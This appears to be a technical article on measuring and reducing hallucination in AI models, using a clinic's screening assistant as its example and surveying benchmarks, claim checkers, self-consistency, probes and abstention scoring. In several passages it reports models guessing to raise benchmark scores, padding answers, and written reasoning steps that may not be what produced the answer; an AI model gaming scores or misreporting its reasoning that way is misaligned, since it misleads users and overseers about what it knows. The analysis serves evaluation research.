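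Models can also be trained to admit when they can't answer. On 200 questions that the supplied knowledge could not answer, the best T5 trained on FaithDial responded appropriately 83.2% of the time. A T5 trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia did so 33.3% of the time, even with a technique meant to limit the effect of bad training examples. The harder case for the clinic is a document on the right subject that lacks the answer. A leaflet on preparing for a colonoscopy could easily pass a relevance check, and the model would then have to detect that the leaflet gives no starting age.

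Some answers take several searches to find. One question in FACTS asks when European regulators granted a certain status to a drug identified only by a database number, so the model must first find out which drug it is. In December 2025, the best model on such questions, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 83.8% correctly, averaging between three and four searches per question. The score counts failures to find a page together with failures to read it properly.

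### An outdated document

An outdated leaflet is a harder problem, and training on faithful replies may make it worse. A model that has learned to follow its source will repeat the leaflet's figure of 50 even when its weights contain the newer one.

WikiChat's time tag is a partial remedy. A "recent" tag on the patient's question would move newer documents up the list, if they have dates and the collection includes the new leaflet. But with three passages in the prompt, the old leaflet might still be included with the new one, and the model might answer from the old one. Dates can also mislead, since a web page from 2024 may repeat advice from 2016. A clinic has few enough leaflets that someone can remove the old ones, which is more dependable than any ranking.

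Benchmark scores help little in judging this risk. Cheng and colleagues limited the FACTS search questions to those whose answers raters thought unlikely to change within five years, and they say their tests do not cover fast-changing information.

### A good document, misread

A model can misread the right document in its prompt, or reach the right answer in the wrong way. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TKFQA, a test for both problems. Each question depends on a table, a passage and a set of linked database facts, with one fact altered in each source. The table might list London as the capital of France, while the passage places London in the United States and the database contains a changed fact about the United States. A model has to follow these altered facts from one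 source to the next.

Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that exactly match the reference answer. Reasoning-chain accuracy measures how well the steps the model writes out match the reference steps, based mainly on whether they name the same entities. The scores below are averages over the six possible orders of the three sources.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Reasoning-chain accuracy |
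|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 79% |
| Grok-4.3 | 79% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 53% |

All 14 models that Chu and colleagues tested scored lower on their reasoning chains than on their final answers. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash names a wrong entity halfway through and still reaches the correct answer. It is unlikely to have remembered that answer, because the links are invented. Either it found a shortcut through the supplied material, or its written steps are not the ones that produced the answer. The chain score measures similarity, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the chains were sound. The high answer scores are also mildly reassuring about cases where sources conflict with what a model learned in training, since the strongest models followed invented facts through three sources more than 80% of the time.

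An assistant that reaches a correct answer by faulty reasoning can get the next question wrong. Suppose it answers "45" for a Black patient, but takes that figure from the line in the Task Force's page about another body's rule, which has everyone else start at 50. The figure is correct, but if the patient then asks about a white spouse of 46, the same reasoning leads to the wrong answer, "50".

For most models, the order of the sources affected the chains more than the answers. Grok-4.3's chain score ranged from 31% to 41%, while its answer score varied by only two points. Training on similar questions with the researchers' own method raised Qwen3-8B from 49% to 91% on answers and from 20% to 84% on chains, though two earlier training methods had already reached about 88% and 79%. All of these gains were measured on test questions built the same way as the training questions.

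FACTS has a separate test with more ordinary documents and longer answers. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include medicine, law and finance. They avoided requests that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each reply. A reply passes only if every claim that needs support has it and the reply properly addresses the request. The second requirement stops a model from scoring well with short, vague replies. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

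In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%. These models are now a year old, but newer models are not always more faithful to their sources. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at answering from memory but worse at keeping to a document, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

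These scores are lower than o3's 85% on TKFQA, but a long reply has many more chances to fail. If a reply makes 15 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, all 15 will be supported only 74% of the time. An assistant that answers only "At 45, if you're at average risk" has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one that adds four paragraphs of background.

The judges also seem stricter than people. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 replies, of which people had rejected about a fifth. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 flagged 115 replies, including 46 of the 68 that people had rejected. If the judges are equally strict on the leaderboard, its scores understate the true share of faithful replies.

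## Testing whether a source supports a claim

A reply can be half right. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes, "Screening now starts at 45, and a colonoscopy is needed every five years." The leaflet in the prompt gives 45 as the starting age for adults at average risk, but ten years as the interval between colonoscopies. A checker that compares the reply with the leaflet typically works in five steps:

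1. It splits the reply into atomic claims: "Screening now starts at 45" and "A colonoscopy is needed every five years." Some checkers cut at punctuation and conjunctions, while others have a language model do the splitting.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone. The first becomes "As of December 2026, bowel-cancer screening starts at 45." If the assistant had written "You need one every five years", this step would replace "one" with "a colonoscopy".
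3. It finds the passages that best match each claim. With a short leaflet, it can use the whole text.
4. It scores entailment. A model estimates the probability that the claim must be true if the passage is. Say the first claim gets 0.97 and the second 0.02.
5. It turns the scores into verdicts, often with a cut-off of 0.5, and combines them.

The simplest way to combine them is to take the share of claims that pass. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in reply $y$, and $p(c)$ is the entailment score of claim $c$, then

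$$S(y) = \frac{|\{c \in C(y) : p(c) \geq 0.5\}|}{|C(y)|} = \frac{1}{2}$$

### How splitting and averaging change the verdict

The score of 0.5 depends on how the checker divides the sentence. Here are four defensible ways to do it:

| Claims the checker extracts | Supported | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The starting age; the interval | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
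| The starting age; the interval; "A colonoscopy is a screening test" | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The starting age; the interval; "The starting age has changed" | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the last row, "now" is read as implying a change, which isn't in the leaflet. The average for the same reply ranges from 0 to 0.67 depending on the split, but the minimum is always 0 because every split contains the wrong interval.

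Padding an answer with accurate claims also raises its average score. If the assistant adds four accurate claims about preparing for a colonoscopy, the average rises to 0.83, and the patient still gets the wrong interval. People who label test data usually avoid this by keeping the strictest label, so that one bad sentence fails the whole answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice. It seems right for a clinic too, though a single false alarm can then fail a correct answer.

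A third option is a weighted average. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes

$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho\,W(X) + W(K)}$$

where $W$ adds up the weights of the claims in a group. The groups are supported claims ($G$), unsupported claims ($U$), contradicted claims ($X$) and claims that add a compatible perspective ($K$). Stronger kinds of evidence carry more weight, so a reading from a measuring tool counts for more than an inference. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a contradiction counts.

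With equal weights, the clinic's reply scores $1/(1+\rho)$. That is 0.5 if $\rho$ is 1, but a perfect 1 if $\rho$ is 0, because the contradicted claim then drops out of the sum. In Kamelhar's tests, setting $\rho$ to 0 raised average scores by 0.04 to 0.06 without changing how many contradictions the judges caught. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, the formula never penalizes contradicting the leaflet more than adding something the leaflet leaves out, though it probably should for medical advice.

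Poor splitting can also distort the verdicts on individual claims. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) report that their rule-based splitter left "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim. The source supported the 15 years but not the date, and the checker gave the whole claim a support score of 0.00. If the system then deletes the claim, it also removes the correct half. Splitting too finely can produce claims that nobody made. For example, "If your colonoscopy is normal, the next is due in ten years" could yield the claim "Your colonoscopy is normal".

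### FActScore and SAFE

Claim-by-claim scoring of long answers became common with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The paper split biographies written by language models into atomic facts and counted the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Nearly every biography mixed true and false statements, so a single verdict on each would have revealed little.

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFE, a method for checking facts, along with a measure that also rewards including enough of them. In SAFE, a language model splits the answer into facts, makes each one self-contained, discards irrelevant ones, and searches Google several times for each of the rest before judging whether it is supported. The measure then combines precision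 with recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by $K$, the number a user is assumed to want, capped at 1. If a patient wants two facts, "Screening starts at 45" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which combine to 0.67. The longer reply with the wrong interval has a precision and recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.5.

SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE correct in 76. That result reflects the crowdworkers' fatigue as much as SAFE's accuracy, and it doesn't show that the search results were right. SAFE would count an outdated web page that gives 50 as the screening age as support for that claim.

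### How the main kinds of checker work

Q2 (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses questions to check dialogue replies. It picks out names and noun phrases in the reply and generates a question that each one answers. For "five years", the question is "How often is a colonoscopy needed?" A second model answers the question from the leaflet and gets "every ten years". An entailment model then compares the two answers, and Q2 averages the results over all the questions. The method shows exactly where the reply and source disagree, but it needs a phrase to ask about, which a reply like "You've got plenty of time" hardly provides.

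Entailment models skip the questions and score a passage and a claim directly. For AlignScore, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, all converted to the same form: does text A support text B? To check a long document, AlignScore cuts it into chunks $d_i$ and the reply into sentences $s_j$. It keeps the best chunk for each sentence and averages over the $n$ sentences:

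$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, p(d_i \text{ supports } s_j)$$

Because AlignScore splits replies into sentences rather than claims, the clinic's sentence would get a single score for both halves.

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is another entailment model, which differs from the others in its training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a claim's support was spread over two sentences. Removing either sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim, so the model had to learn to combine sentences instead of matching words. The trained model was small but about as accurate as GPT-4 at checking claims against sources.

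LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reads the leaflet, the question and the answer together, without any splitting, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. In the clinic's reply, it should mark "five". The researchers trained it on answers in which people had marked the unsupported words.

The remaining option is to ask a general language model. Mulakkayala and colleagues show their judge the source and a claim, ask whether the source supports the claim, and read off the probabilities of the two possible next words:

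$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return such probabilities directly instead of writing text. TypeSafe's Jev is one of them. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks for faults in AI output, including six on hallucination. Tailoring the question to each benchmark barely helped, but reducing the probabilities to yes or no made it noticeably harder to rank faulty items above sound ones.

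All of these methods compare a reply with a source text. Checks that use no source, such as asking the model the same question again, have different weaknesses.

### What RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact contain

RAGTruth is the set of marked answers used to train LettuceDetect. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that it contains 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts, from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news articles, and described businesses from Yelp data. Annotators marked every unsupported word and sorted the errors into four types, based on whether the error conflicts with the source or has no basis in it, and whether it is evident or subtle. The wrong colonoscopy interval would be a conflict.

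The models made these errors on their own, which is a strength, but the errors are unevenly spread across models and tasks. In the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates from 4.4% of answers for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2. The models also make many more errors on the Yelp task than on the others. A detector can therefore score above chance by recognizing the task or the writing style, without comparing the answer with its source.

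LLM-AggreFact combines eleven existing datasets, including RAGTruth, into one format. Each example has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The other datasets include summaries of news and meetings, Wikipedia sentences with their cited pages, answers from AI search engines, and answers to expert-written questions. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) count 29,320 test claims in *GauntletScore*, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth.

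In RAGTruth's share, about 92% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 92% of the time. The public leaderboard uses balanced accuracy instead:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims caught}\right)$$

Accepting everything earns 50% on this measure. The leaderboard averages it over the eleven sets, counting each equally.

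### How accurate current checkers are

In mid-November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard. The best of them, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which their company sells. It breaks a claim into parts, has two or three models check each part, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's result is about two points wide, and the top five published systems are within one point of each other, so the order at the top means very little.

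Checkers with similar averages can make quite different mistakes. Readers A and B are two of the commercial models inside GauntletScore, tested here by themselves:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Reader A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

Suppose 5% of the claims made by the clinic's assistant are unsupported. At the rates in the table, GauntletScore would catch about 39 of the 50 unsupported claims in every 1,000, and would wrongly flag about 172 of the 950 supported ones. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If the clinic withheld every reply with a flagged claim, only 37% of replies with five claims, all supported, would get through, assuming independent errors. With Reader A, 56% would get through, but it would miss a third of the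 unsupported claims. A checker tuned to a small set of leaflets might do much better than these averages, but a clinic would need to measure that before letting a checker block replies.

Mulakkayala and colleagues found the same problem. They ran their claim checker on RAGTruth answers that another detector had already flagged, where errors were more common than usual. It caught 85.8% of the claims that overlapped text annotators had marked as errors, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged overlapped such text. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. The cut-off of 0.5 was also a poor choice, since the lowest of the seven they tried, 0.1, gave the best balance between missed errors and false alarms.

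In a May 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues compared checkers on four sets of questions with reference documents. They scored the checkers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors caught). The judge below is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the trained detector is a version of Mistral 7B that they fine-tuned on each set's own labels.

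| Test set | Source of the errors | Judge, F1 | Trained detector, F1 | Judge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model wrote them on request | 0.825 | 0.996 | 81.5% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | Arose naturally | 0.617 | 0.671 | 80.6% |
| Dolly | Arose naturally | 0.651 | not tested | 69.7% |
| TRIVIA+ | Arose naturally | 0.694 | 0.663 | 74.9% |

The trained detector is almost perfect on HaluEval and mediocre on natural errors. Errors written on request apparently have a recognizable style, which a detector can learn instead of learning to check facts. A high score on such errors is therefore poor evidence that a checker will work on a real assistant. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ themselves. They picked questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so TRIVIA+ contains more errors than an ordinary sample would.

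The plain judge did about as well as the trained detector on natural errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes another test, which added more and more errors to correct answers, so that a good checker's score should fall steadily. For a small Gemma model acting as judge, the correlation between errors and score was −0.63, where −1 would be ideal. It was −0.82 when a larger Gemma model only split the answer into sentences and an entailment model scored each one. The difference in model size makes this comparison less clear, but judges generally did worse in the test. This may be because they score the whole answer at once, and can notice that something is wrong without gauging how much is wrong.

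### Where checkers fail

Numbers are hard to check because matching the digits isn't enough. Suppose the clinic's leaflet also gives five years as the interval for flexible sigmoidoscopy. A checker that looks for "five years" might then pass the wrong claim about colonoscopies. Strict matching can also reject a supported claim, for instance when a reply uses "a decade" and the leaflet uses "ten years". In the test, GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers in the claim and the source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

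Human annotators miss wrong numbers as well. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases in which a refined set of RAGTruth labels differs from the original. In 676 cases, the refined labels mark at least one error where the original annotators marked none. About a quarter of the newly marked passages are numerical or logical slips, and the largest group, 39%, are generalizations that go beyond the source. Training a detector on the original labels therefore trains it to accept such errors. LettuceDetect, for example, flagged nothing in an answer that called a country a "common route" for people joining an organization, although the source did not go that far.

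Negation is hard to check because it changes a sentence's meaning but few of its words. "You don't need a colonoscopy every five years" shares nearly all its words with the claim it contradicts, and the early checkers tested on BEGIN tended to treat shared wording as support. Claims that something is absent from a source are even harder to check. No single passage can support the statement "The leaflet doesn't recommend a blood test", so a checker that retrieves the best-matching passage has nothing useful to compare it with. The leaderboard reports scores by data set, not by type of error, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining inaccuracy comes from negation.

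Some claims need support from two passages. One page of a leaflet might give 45 as the starting age for adults at average risk, and another might explain that a parent with Lynch syndrome puts someone outside that group. Together they support "The starting age of 45 doesn't apply to you, because your mother has Lynch syndrome." AlignScore compares the sentence with each chunk separately and keeps the highest score, so if the two facts fall in different chunks, neither chunk is enough to support the sentence. MiniCheck's training data addresses this problem, but only for passages that the model reads together.

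Claims are generally harder to check against long sources. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.722 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.621 for longer ones, while the trained detector's fell from 0.702 to 0.504. Checking smaller pieces seems to help. In LLM-AggreFact's set of summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with Reader A's 21. It made many of the extra catches by reading a summary one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail. On the Wikipedia set, the same strictness led it to reject fair paraphrases, and it accepted only 71% of supported claims, compared with Reader A's 88%.

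Checking a claim against specialist text often requires knowledge that the text leaves out. For example, a leaflet might advise people with Lynch syndrome to follow a separate screening schedule. This supports the claim "People with some inherited conditions need a different schedule", but only a reader who knows that Lynch syndrome is inherited can tell. A checker that uses only the text will reject the claim, while one that also uses its own medical knowledge may rely on an outdated screening age.

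The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact reach only 59% to 61% balanced accuracy on expert-written questions, where guessing would score 50%. Mistakes in the labels may partly explain the low scores, because specialist text is hard for people too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers from chatbots, found that first-pass annotators missed errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. A model acting as judge found some additional errors but missed others that the annotators had caught.

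### Why scores on different sets can't be compared

Jev's two scores on RAGTruth, 87% and 0.79, are not comparable because they come from different metrics, model outputs and labels. The 87%, from the leaderboard, is balanced accuracy on single claims from 2023 models, labelled by humans. The 0.79, from Guo and colleagues, is the probability that Jev ranks a random faulty answer above a random sound one. They used 300 whole answers from a newer and smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, labelled by GPT-4o.

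Scores that use the same data set and metric aren't always comparable. Chen and colleagues' trained detector has an F1 of 0.67 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. A Llama 2 13B detector trained by Mulakkayala and colleagues averages 0.79 over its four usable runs, but that score covers all three RAGTruth tasks, including the Yelp descriptions, where errors are much more common.

A detector's F1 depends partly on how many of the answers contain errors. If a fraction $p$ of the answers contain an error, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.67 on HaluEval, where half of the answers are wrong, and 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are wrong. Chen and colleagues' judge was about equally accurate on HaluEval (81.5%) and RAGTruth (80.6%), but its F1 was 0.825 on HaluEval and 0.617 on RAGTruth.

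Another problem for word-level detectors is that people disagree about where an error begins and ends. One annotator might mark "five" in the clinic's reply, and another might mark "every five years". In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored the same prediction against labels for characters, words, named items and whole sentences, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

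The source of the labels can matter more than any of this. Chen and colleagues gave their judge three worked examples and scored it on TRIVIA+ against two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels from essentially the same judge without the examples, and 0.69 against human labels. The first score counted a mistake as a correct answer whenever both versions of the judge made it.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues looked for such faults in cases where Jev confidently disagreed with existing labels, and their audit changed the status of 8 of the 44 benchmarks. None of the eight was a hallucination benchmark. In one, labels meant to show whether a model gave in to the user's opinion recorded whether its answer was correct. In another, two judge models given the same official instructions agreed barely more often than chance.

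## Judging doubt without a source, and declining to answer

A checker that compares answers with a leaflet can't help if the clinic's search finds nothing relevant or the assistant answers without searching. The system can still look for signs that the model is guessing. It can ask the question again and see whether the answers disagree, measure how much their meanings vary, or examine the activity inside the network. If the signs are strong enough, the assistant can decline to answer.

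### Asking the question again

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) rests on a simple expectation. A model that has learned a fact should give much the same answer every time, while invented details should vary, because the software picks each word partly at random. The method takes the answer meant for the user, has the model answer the same question $N$ more times, and compares each sentence $s$ with the extra answers. In one version, an entailment model does the comparing:

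$$S(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(\text{answer } n \text{ contradicts } s)$$

A score near 1 means most of the extra answers contradict the sentence. Some off-the-shelf safety software now runs this kind of check.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example that this method should catch. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer contradicts the other two, so any of them would score close to 1.

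Answers can also differ in wording but agree in substance, such as "at 45" and "from your 45th birthday". Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the formula as

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

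where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer and $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. A simple estimate of $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of the answers that fall into the group. Suppose the clinic's model answers ten times, and six answers mean 45, three mean 50 and one means 40. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

If all ten answers mean 45, the entropy is 0, however they are worded. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "45" would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The three birthdays give 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

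The grouping is only as accurate as the entailment model that produces it. "At 45, if you're at average risk" does not entail "At 45", so a strict model would put the two answers in different groups, and the method would count the careful wording as doubt.

### Reading the activations

Both methods multiply the cost of every reply. A probe needs only one answer. As text passes through a network, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for many answers that they know to be right or wrong, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart:

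$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled answers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that activations carry information about accuracy and uncertainty.

A similar method uses attention values, which measure how much the model draws on each part of its input. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) calculated how much attention Llama 3 8B gave each retrieved passage while it wrote an answer, relative to the passages and the answer so far. A simple classifier used these ratios to predict whether the answer was consistent with a reference. It scored at most 77% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This version needs retrieved passages, so it could help detect that the model wrote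 "50" while giving little attention to the leaflet, but not that it made up an answer when there was no leaflet.

Probes have two practical drawbacks. Companies that sell access to their models seldom expose the activations, so a clinic would probably need an open model. A probe may also learn quirks of its training questions, as the title of *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* suggests.

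### Errors that the model repeats

Suppose the clinic's model answers the screening question ten times and gives "50" every time. The answers all agree, so the SelfCheckGPT score is close to 0 and the semantic entropy is exactly 0. A probe would probably miss the error too, because a figure so common in the training text should produce much the same activations as a familiar true fact. Someone could train a probe on outdated facts, but they would first need to know which facts had changed.

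Kalai and colleagues' theory helps explain which errors vary from one answer to the next. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and models fresh from their initial training, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. They prove that such a model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are guesses, so they vary. The old screening age is different because the model saw it often in training. That error is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out", where a model repeats errors in its training text.

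Even when wrong answers vary, they may not vary much. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most 0.69. A model that answered "45" half the time and "50" the other half would also have an entropy of 0.69, although it would be right half the time.

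In *FAITH*, Dong and colleagues put each question to a model six times and sorted the questions by whether any answer matched the reference answer and whether the entropy of the answers was 0. If the clinic's model answered "50" six times, they would class it as lacking the knowledge but answering honestly. Six correct answers of "45" would have the same entropy, and only the reference answer separates the two cases. Researchers have reference answers for their training questions, but the clinic's assistant has none for a patient's question. Dong and colleagues also train a second model to predict the class from the question alone, which avoids the repeated sampling. That model could learn which kinds of question produce stable errors, but only from errors that someone had already identified.

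Kim and colleagues' rewording tests showed that stable errors are common enough to matter. These signals are better suited to questions about obscure facts than to guidance that has changed.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model may also guess when it has good reason to doubt its answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

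OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

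$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points from answering and should decline. One that is 80% sure expects $0.2$ and should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be explicit and that established benchmarks, including those that test skills such as programming, should adopt it. They think a few separate hallucination tests will change little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. That is plausible, but they show only that guessing raises scores, not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores.

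The remedy also relies on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. If the clinic's model is 95% sure of "50", the rule requires it to answer, whether or not that is correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but less closely afterwards.

### Removing doubtful claims

For a long answer, a system can drop the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Conformal factuality, a method that Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, does this with a statistical guarantee. The clinic would first choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and then proceed as follows:

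1. It collects $n$ typical questions, has the model answer them, and splits the answers into claims. People mark each claim true or false.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that agree with it.
3. For each answer, it finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
4. It sorts these cut-offs from low to high and picks the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th.
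5. In each new answer, it removes every claim that scores at or below the chosen cut-off.

The probability that all the claims left in a new answer are true is then at least $1-\alpha$, here 90%. An answer with no claims left also counts as error-free, so a very strict system can meet the guarantee by removing almost all claims.

Suppose the model always repeats the error "Screening starts at 50", so the claim gets the highest possible score. If such errors are rare among the 99 answers, the cut-off stays below that score and the claim reaches the patient, as part of the permitted 10%. If they occur in more than a tenth of the answers, the cut-off rises to the top of the scale and removes every claim, including the true ones.

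The guarantee assumes that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could all have come from the same pool in any order. A change in medical advice breaks this assumption. If the clinic labelled its answers in 2020, it marked "50" as true, and the resulting cut-off offers no protection against that answer now. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it could hold overall while patients with unusual family histories get errors much more often than one time in ten.

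Geissler and colleagues applied the same statistics to retrieved passages instead of claims, and some results fell far short of the target. They kept only passages that scored above a calibrated cut-off. With an error rate of 10%, about 90% of questions should have kept at least one passage. Most of their 13 data sets came close, but two sets of financial questions reached only 76% and 61%. The search program often left the right passage out of its top ten, so the calibration data did not represent the passages that mattered. On the 61% set, filtering reduced the share of answers consistent with the reference from 65% to 50%.

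### Scores from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models' recall of facts in business, health, law, software and other fields. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include partial answers and refusals. If a model gets $R$ questions in 100 right and has a hallucination rate of $h$, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is

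$$W = h\,(100 - R)$$

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 2 if it gets half of them right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions per 100 that it didn't answer correctly.

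Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, did worse on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. Those scores imply about 24 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of about 73%. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the newer one drops questions that had become too easy.

The choice between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each error, as Kalai and colleagues' rule does with a threshold of 0.5. The table scores Fable 5.2 and a cautious model under harsher penalties. The cautious model gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong, as Argon would with an accuracy of 50%.

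| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point ($t = 0.5$) | 67 | 48 |
| 3 points ($t = 0.75$) | 43 | 44 |
| 9 points ($t = 0.9$) | −29 | 32 |

With a penalty of 3, the two are nearly equal. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told the penalty was 9, so the last row is somewhat unfair to it.

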